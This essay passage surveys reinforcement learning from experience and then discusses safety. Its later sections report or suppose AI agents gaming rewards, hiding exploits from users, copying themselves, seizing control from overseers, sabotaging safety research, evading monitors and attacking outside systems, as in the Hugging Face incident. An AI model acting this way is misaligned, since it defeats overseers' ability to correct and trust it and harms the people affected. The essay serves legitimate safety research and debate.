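The final agent earned some reward on every held-out test task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, since the agent only had to meet the goal for one moment in two minutes. It could also play hide and seek and capture the flag, which weren't in its training. In another test, it had to reach a pyramid on a raised floor that had no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues accept that the agent may have just been throwing objects because it was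 stuck.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, AdA. The researchers added hidden rules to XLand. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and leave a purple cube. AdA got several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each at a task, and it remembered earlier attempts while its weights stayed fixed. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people did, though the people complained of lag.

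AdA is good evidence for Silver and Sutton, because it shows that an agent can learn how to learn quickly without human text. But it failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in XLand. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also produced better agents than training on 200 million. AdA seems to have generalized about as far as the variety its designers provided, which is what Javed would expect.

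AdA also needed 100 billion steps of training, which would be more than 400 years of play at its normal rate of 7.5 steps a second.

Silver and Sutton say that agents trained in simulators failed to cross into open-ended reality because a game has a single, precisely defined reward, while real problems have many that seem ill-defined. They say that human data then provided the missing breadth but took away the agents' ability to discover things for themselves, and they want to combine breadth with discovery. Their proposal is close to the human-data-first position. Silver's company has chosen the harder route of doing without pretraining, and will need an environment much richer than XLand.

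### Environments for language-model agents

A pretrained agent needs less from its environment because it has already learned what mugs and bug reports are and mostly needs practice. An environment for such an agent has a starting state, a set of possible actions, rules for what happens after each action, and observations to send back to the agent. It also has a verifier, which scores the result, and a way to reset the environment.

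A developer can make a programming environment the way SWE-bench Verified problems were made, from an old bug in a public project and the project's own tests. The tests should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired version. The agent should also succeed on some attempts but not all, since an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same reward. These checks still miss many problems, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed.

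Building environments by hand takes a lot of work, and each one stops being useful once the agent masters it. Language models can write new ones, but they also write bad verifiers, so developers have to generate far more than they need and throw many away.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by modifying existing environments and keeping their verifiers. In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. The method can change this setup in three ways. A "stage" changes the starting state, perhaps by hiding the mug in a closed drawer. A "contract" changes what the agent can see or do, perhaps by shortening the description of the room. A "chain" adds another task, such as heating a potato.

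A language model chooses the stages and contracts:

1. It examines the agent's attempts at a task.
2. It diagnoses a weakness, such as a failure to look inside containers.
3. It writes a change that targets the weakness.
4. It runs the agent in the new version and keeps the change if the task is now challenging but still solvable. Otherwise it revises the change or gives up.

Huang and colleagues tried two ways of learning from this practice. In one, the weights stayed frozen and the agent used written lessons taken from its attempts. In the other, GRPO trained the weights of a different, smaller model. These are the success rates on new ALFWorld tasks:

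| Learning method | New tasks | Original environments | Modified environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written lessons | Familiar kinds | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Written lessons | Unfamiliar kinds | 61.4% | 70.4% |
| GRPO | Familiar kinds | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| GRPO | Unfamiliar kinds | 89.6% | 88.8% |

The modified environments helped the written lessons most on unfamiliar tasks, but they helped GRPO only on familiar ones. The GRPO-trained model was already solving nearly 90% of the unfamiliar tasks, so it had less room to improve. A stricter test of the written lessons left one type of chore out of the practice. The average gain fell to 3.1 points, with results ranging from a 16.4-point gain for cleaning to an 8.7-point loss for heating.

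The experiment partly answers Javed's question about the holiday. A model designed the changes, and in the tests of written lessons the agent was the same model, so no stronger expert was involved. But people had built the original environments and verifiers.

Some of the programming tasks also show what Sutton means by a small world. The designer model broke the usual command for running tests, and the agent learned a workaround that is useful only where that command is broken. By the third round of changes, the agent was solving about a third of the training tasks on every attempt, and the designer couldn't find harder versions that were still solvable. Even so, after training on 300 modified environments, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 47.7% to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% after training on 300 original ones.

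### Simulators learned from video

A learned simulator uses predictions instead of hand-written rules. It predicts the next frame of a video from the previous frames and the agent's latest action, adds that frame to the history, and repeats the process for the next action. It can be trained on a fixed dataset and still respond to what the agent does. This complicates both camps' positions, because the agent learns by acting in a world derived from recordings.

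Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a user can explore at 24 frames a second. DeepMind has used worlds like these to train SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model that plays 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 first learned from human players. In unfamiliar worlds, Gemini then set it tasks and scored its attempts, and DeepMind used the results to train the next version. On a set of complex tasks, people completed 71% and the first SIMA completed 31%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's rate.

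When models generate the world, the tasks and the scores, no outside check will reveal a mistake the models share. These worlds are also short-lived. At its launch, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, allowed a limited range of actions and struggled to simulate several independent characters. It could show a tutor what a classroom looks like, but not how a pupil's Spanish changes over a school year.

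"Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models" (2025), by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, tested a longer task, mining a diamond in the game Minecraft, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned a model of the game from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model. It never practised in the actual game, yet it sometimes mined a diamond there. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, so the method can work but has not been shown to be reliable.

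### Robots that improve from their own attempts

Robots have to deal with friction and wear even when simulations leave them out. An early system, QT-Opt, learned to pick up objects from more than 580,000 real attempts, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Google collected them with seven robots over about four months. Few developers would have the resources to collect that much data for every household chore.

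Pretraining makes practice go further. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations and then from its own work. The method, called RECAP, has these steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, such as making an espresso, and a person can take over to correct it.
2. The team labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing successfully.
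4. RECAP uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected.
5. The robot model learns from both kinds of action, along with their marks. When it goes back to work, the software asks it for the better kind.

Step 3 gives the robot a value function, the main part of Sutton's answer to delayed rewards. The marks let the model learn from a failed attempt without copying its mistakes.

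The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when folding varied laundry and making espresso as a version that hadn't used data from the robot's own attempts, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at everything except the varied laundry. "RL Token" (2026), by Charles Xu and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, reports faster learning on delicate jobs such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, robots did the hardest part of a job up to three times as fast.

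These results favour training on human data first and learning from experience afterwards. This still falls short of the continuous stream of experience Sutton describes. Folding a shirt takes only minutes, and *Physical AI* (2026) explains that robots using RECAP don't learn after every action. They collect a batch of experience, then the developer updates the model and can test it on the robot to see whether it has improved.

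Sutton's non-profit, the Openmind Research Institute, is working with Tashan Technology on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, which aims to build robots that can survive months of trial and error instead of days. In 金's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), Sutton explains that ordinary robots break easily because their designers expect them to carry out instructions precisely, not to experiment. He compares this longer practice to the years that small children spend learning to walk and grasp things. He also wants an agent to reward itself for learning progress and to move on when it gets bored. If that works, nobody would have to design a curriculum like XLand's, but the kindergarten hasn't published any results yet.

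### Learning from customers

A software product can gather real experience much faster than a robot. In September 2025, Cursor described how it trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on what programmers do with its suggestions. The reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

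0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor said the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Cursor trained on live use, and could release a version and collect the data for its next update in one and a half to two hours. At more than 400 million requests a day, that is at least 25 million per update, a scale few laboratories could simulate.

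But the reward arrives within seconds, before anyone knows whether the code will cause problems next month. In Silver and Sutton's terms, it is closer to prejudgement than to a grounded reward. A language app that learned from whether pupils enjoyed each lesson could also update within hours, but it might teach them very little Spanish. If it learned from exam results instead, it would be learning from what matters, but it would have to wait months for them.

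### What copies can speed up

Faster computers can't shorten tasks that have to run in real time. An agent doing a month-long task gets only 12 results a year. If it succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 14 percentage points, so it could improve a lot during the year without anyone being able to tell.

Copies that share their experience help a lot with this. Ten thousand of them would produce 120,000 results a year, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.14 points if the results were independent. They could try 100 teaching methods at once, each with 100 pupils.

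The results wouldn't be fully independent, however, because the same events affect many copies. If the correlation between any two results in the same month is ρ, then n copies provide about as much information about the average success rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 99. A harder exam, for example, could lower every pupil's mark at once. This matters less when the copies compare two methods in the same month, since the harder exam affects both groups. But no number of copies can show this year how a method will work with next year's exam.

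Running more copies also doesn't shorten the wait for each result. If training needs 500 updates, it would take 250 days with 12-hour attempts but almost 42 years with month-long ones, however many copies ran. A developer could start a few hundred copies each day so that the model eventually gets daily updates, but each result would come from a month-old version of the model.

The main way around long delays is to learn before the final result arrives, using estimates like those in RECAP or temporal-difference learning. A robot folding shirts can check its estimates against thousands of finished attempts, but an agent running a start-up that takes ten years to pay off has no similar record. If a million copies of the agent each founded a company today, they would have plenty of sales figures within a year, but they wouldn't learn which of those figures had been worth pursuing for another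 nine.

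## Does training on long-run outcomes make agents unsafe?

Some researchers oppose training on long-run outcomes because they expect it to produce very capable agents. An agent rewarded for results over a year has that long to find ways of earning the reward that nobody intended.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals by themselves give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can detect that it is upsetting someone. Users can correct a bad reward once they see what it leads to. Real-world experiments also take time, including trials of drugs that AI helped to design, and this may put "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

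Slow experiments hold back progress only in fields that depend on them, and much software research does not. Slow results also mean that mistakes are discovered later, including mistakes in the reward.

### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton's plan for keeping such agents under control relies on the adjustable reward they propose for general assistants. At the lower level the agent maximises the reward, and at the upper level the user's feedback adjusts it. For a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness", a very simple version might be

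reward = w₁ · (thousands of steps a day) + w₂ · (hours of sleep)

Suppose both weights start at 1. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps eight hours earns the agent 16 points. The agent then finds that it can push the user to 16,000 steps and six hours of sleep, which earns 22. The exhausted user complains, and the upper level raises w₂ to 5. The old routine is now worth 48 points and the exhausting one 46, so the agent returns to the old routine.

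Silver and Sutton think this could also stop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, because signs of human concern would change its reward long before it finished. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another when someone games those goals. They admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

But suppose the agent attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker and records 100,000 steps. With eight hours of sleep, that earns 140 points. Changing the weights won't help unless w₁, the weight on steps, falls to zero, because shaking the tracker records more steps than walking. The user's complaints could lower the reward, so the agent would also gain by hiding the shaker.

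### Byrnes's objection

The paint shaker comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by RL. He thinks their plan for controlling it would fail:

1. The reward will pay for some behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.
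2. The agent plans with a learned value function, which can differ from the reward in new situations. Training corrects the difference only after the agent has acted. That is too late if its plan was to copy itself to another computer.
3. Developers now deal with both problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the environment, and trying again. An agent that plans well enough will treat this as one more obstacle and may hide what it is doing.
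4. Learning what people want doesn't make an agent care about them. Seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream teaches you how to get ice cream, but gives you no reason to queue unless you already like it.
5. The upper level only chooses among possible rewards. If every one of them is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, choosing cleverly doesn't help.

Byrnes calls the range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". In his Spanish example, an agent with a five-year goal could improve its chances by gathering money around the world, or by bribing or threatening whoever runs the exam.

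The fifth step depends on how Byrnes interprets a vague proposal. He imagines an upper level that sets weights on about 100 measurements, and he calls this a big "if". Silver and Sutton's reward network also receives the agent's interactions with the user, so it might learn to penalise the paint shaker. But then the reward depends partly on what the user says, and the agent can gain by deceiving or pressuring the user. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

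Byrnes's third step requires an agent with goals long-term enough that hiding helps achieve them. A commenter on his later post, *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argued that seizing power is worthwhile only if the benefit comes within the period the reward covers, which is currently short. The commenter agreed that training for short-term goals might accidentally produce long-term ones, but thought this justified saying "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed".

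### Securing the reward

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect unsafe behaviour. If a capable agent's objective is to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process.

The strength of the incentive depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 every day, and each day there is a 1% chance that its overseers stop the payments for good. If the discount factor γ is 0.999, the agent's expected return is about 91, but securing the payments permanently would raise it to 1,000. An attempt to take control would be worthwhile with only a 10% chance of success, even if failure ended the payments. If γ is 0.9, the two returns are about 9.2 and 10, so the attempt would need a 92% chance of success.

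Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from RL to all agents that plan far ahead. They also doubt that testing would reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, explains that it is hard to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

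The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) objects that reinforcement needn't make a system value reward. In psychology, a reward can be whatever makes a response more likely. GRPO works this way, since it raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts. The objection is much weaker against an agent like Sutton's OaK, which would choose its actions by predicting how much reward they lead to. Even a model trained with GRPO might come to represent its grader and do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, a tendency that OpenAI calls reward-seeking.

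### Predicting without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Cohen's co-authors, wants to build systems with no goals to protect. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), written with a larger group, proposes a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that might explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. It could estimate Ana's chance of passing her Spanish exam if her lessons switched to conversation, but it wouldn't teach her.

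Bengio's group also suggests using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. The threshold would have to be extremely low for an agent that acts often. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, you would expect three or four harmful actions a year.

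With a system that only predicts, somebody else still has to do the work. A user could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action, but this would make the predictor part of an agent. The system would also learn about the effects of actions only from other people's experiments, which is the weakness Sutton sees in learning from records. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system.

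### Judging each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, keep the agent but remove its reason to plan for distant rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It differs from ordinary RL in what each action gets credit for:

ordinary RL: reward now + all later rewards, discounted

MONA: reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

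A MONA tutor would get credit for a lesson if an experienced teacher thought it would help Ana in the long run. It would never learn from her exam mark, so its training would give it no reason to interfere with the exam.

In the simplest experiment, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the results for small neural networks from the data that DeepMind released, along with those of a new test that used a learned judge:

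| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, which is a huge advantage. The learned judge is closer to what a developer would have, but the agent trained with it had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath therefore attributes that agent's failures mostly to too little training.

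Another DeepMind experiment shows why the judge mustn't see the outcome. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan based on the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary RL taught the model to convey nationality through tone, such as by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based approval on the later decision of a separate, fixed model, the model again learned to signal nationality.

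MONA therefore relies on the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to abandon, and gives up rewards grounded in distant consequences. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would have trouble finding AlphaGo's move 37, because no human overseer would have seen the point of it. MONA can still surpass the people it learns from, because they only have to recognise a good action, not think of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ideal MONA agent does at least as well as an expert who can accurately judge, for each possible action, how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards.

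The method doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, and the follow-up post *MONA three month later* says the method doesn't directly address an agent that learns the wrong goal. Byrnes finds the method too limiting because he thinks general AI probably needs long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

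### Reward hacking in trained models

Agents have since given developers more reason to worry. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often cheat on the tests that check their work. Some mention the instruction not to cheat in their reasoning, then ignore it.

A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming, then trained it in real RL environments where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive about its goals, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable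 in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so the spread to other misconduct seems to have depended on how the model interpreted cheating.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic repeated the idea on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The model they started from never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved wherever there was no obvious grader. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode, so it wasn't the long-term planner that Cohen and colleagues fear.

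In a real attack in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received, by mistake, tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some risked their own scores to find information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was simply maximising its own reward.

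METR's investigation didn't cover the agents' training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular RL runs reinforced such behaviour. Qi and colleagues think reward hacking during training is a plausible cause.

### Is experience the problem, or the reward?

All of these agents did their RL in bounded episodes rather than in a stream of experience lasting months, and in Anthropic's experiments the misconduct resulted from rewarding cheating. This suggests that the problem is badly specified rewards more than experience as such. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the well-behaved starting version in Anthropic's 2026 study had also had less RL. A better comparison would be with another copy given the same amount of RL in environments where it couldn't cheat.

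Anthropic's ordinary models offer a rough comparison, since the company tries to keep reward hacking out of their training. Even so, *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports three cases in which a Claude model began hacking outside systems during an evaluation, and says that Anthropic paused its riskiest RL work.

Longer tasks make a bad reward harder to avoid. A reviewer can read a short program and see whether it solves the problem or only passes the tests. But if a tutoring agent is rewarded for a pupil's exam mark after 200 lessons, that mark depends on thousands of decisions that nobody watched. The agent also has many more ways to raise the mark, because it can influence the pupil, the records and perhaps the exam.

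Byrnes thinks imitation makes today's language models safer, because they get most of their behaviour from people, most of whom care about others. That is plausible for a model fresh from pretraining, but Anthropic's cheating models also started from human text. Human data doesn't always improve behaviour, either. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents which only discussed a model's tendency to cheat could either increase or reduce its cheating. Starting from human data seems to give a model decent habits, but enough RL with flawed rewards can override them, at least when its context suggests that it is being graded. An agent that Silver trained from scratch wouldn't start with those habits.

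Human data has another advantage for safety. METR could investigate the agents' motives because the agents reasoned in something close to English and wrote messages to one another. If they had used the more efficient, non-human forms of thought that Silver and Sutton hope for, investigators would have seen the attack but might never have learned its purpose.
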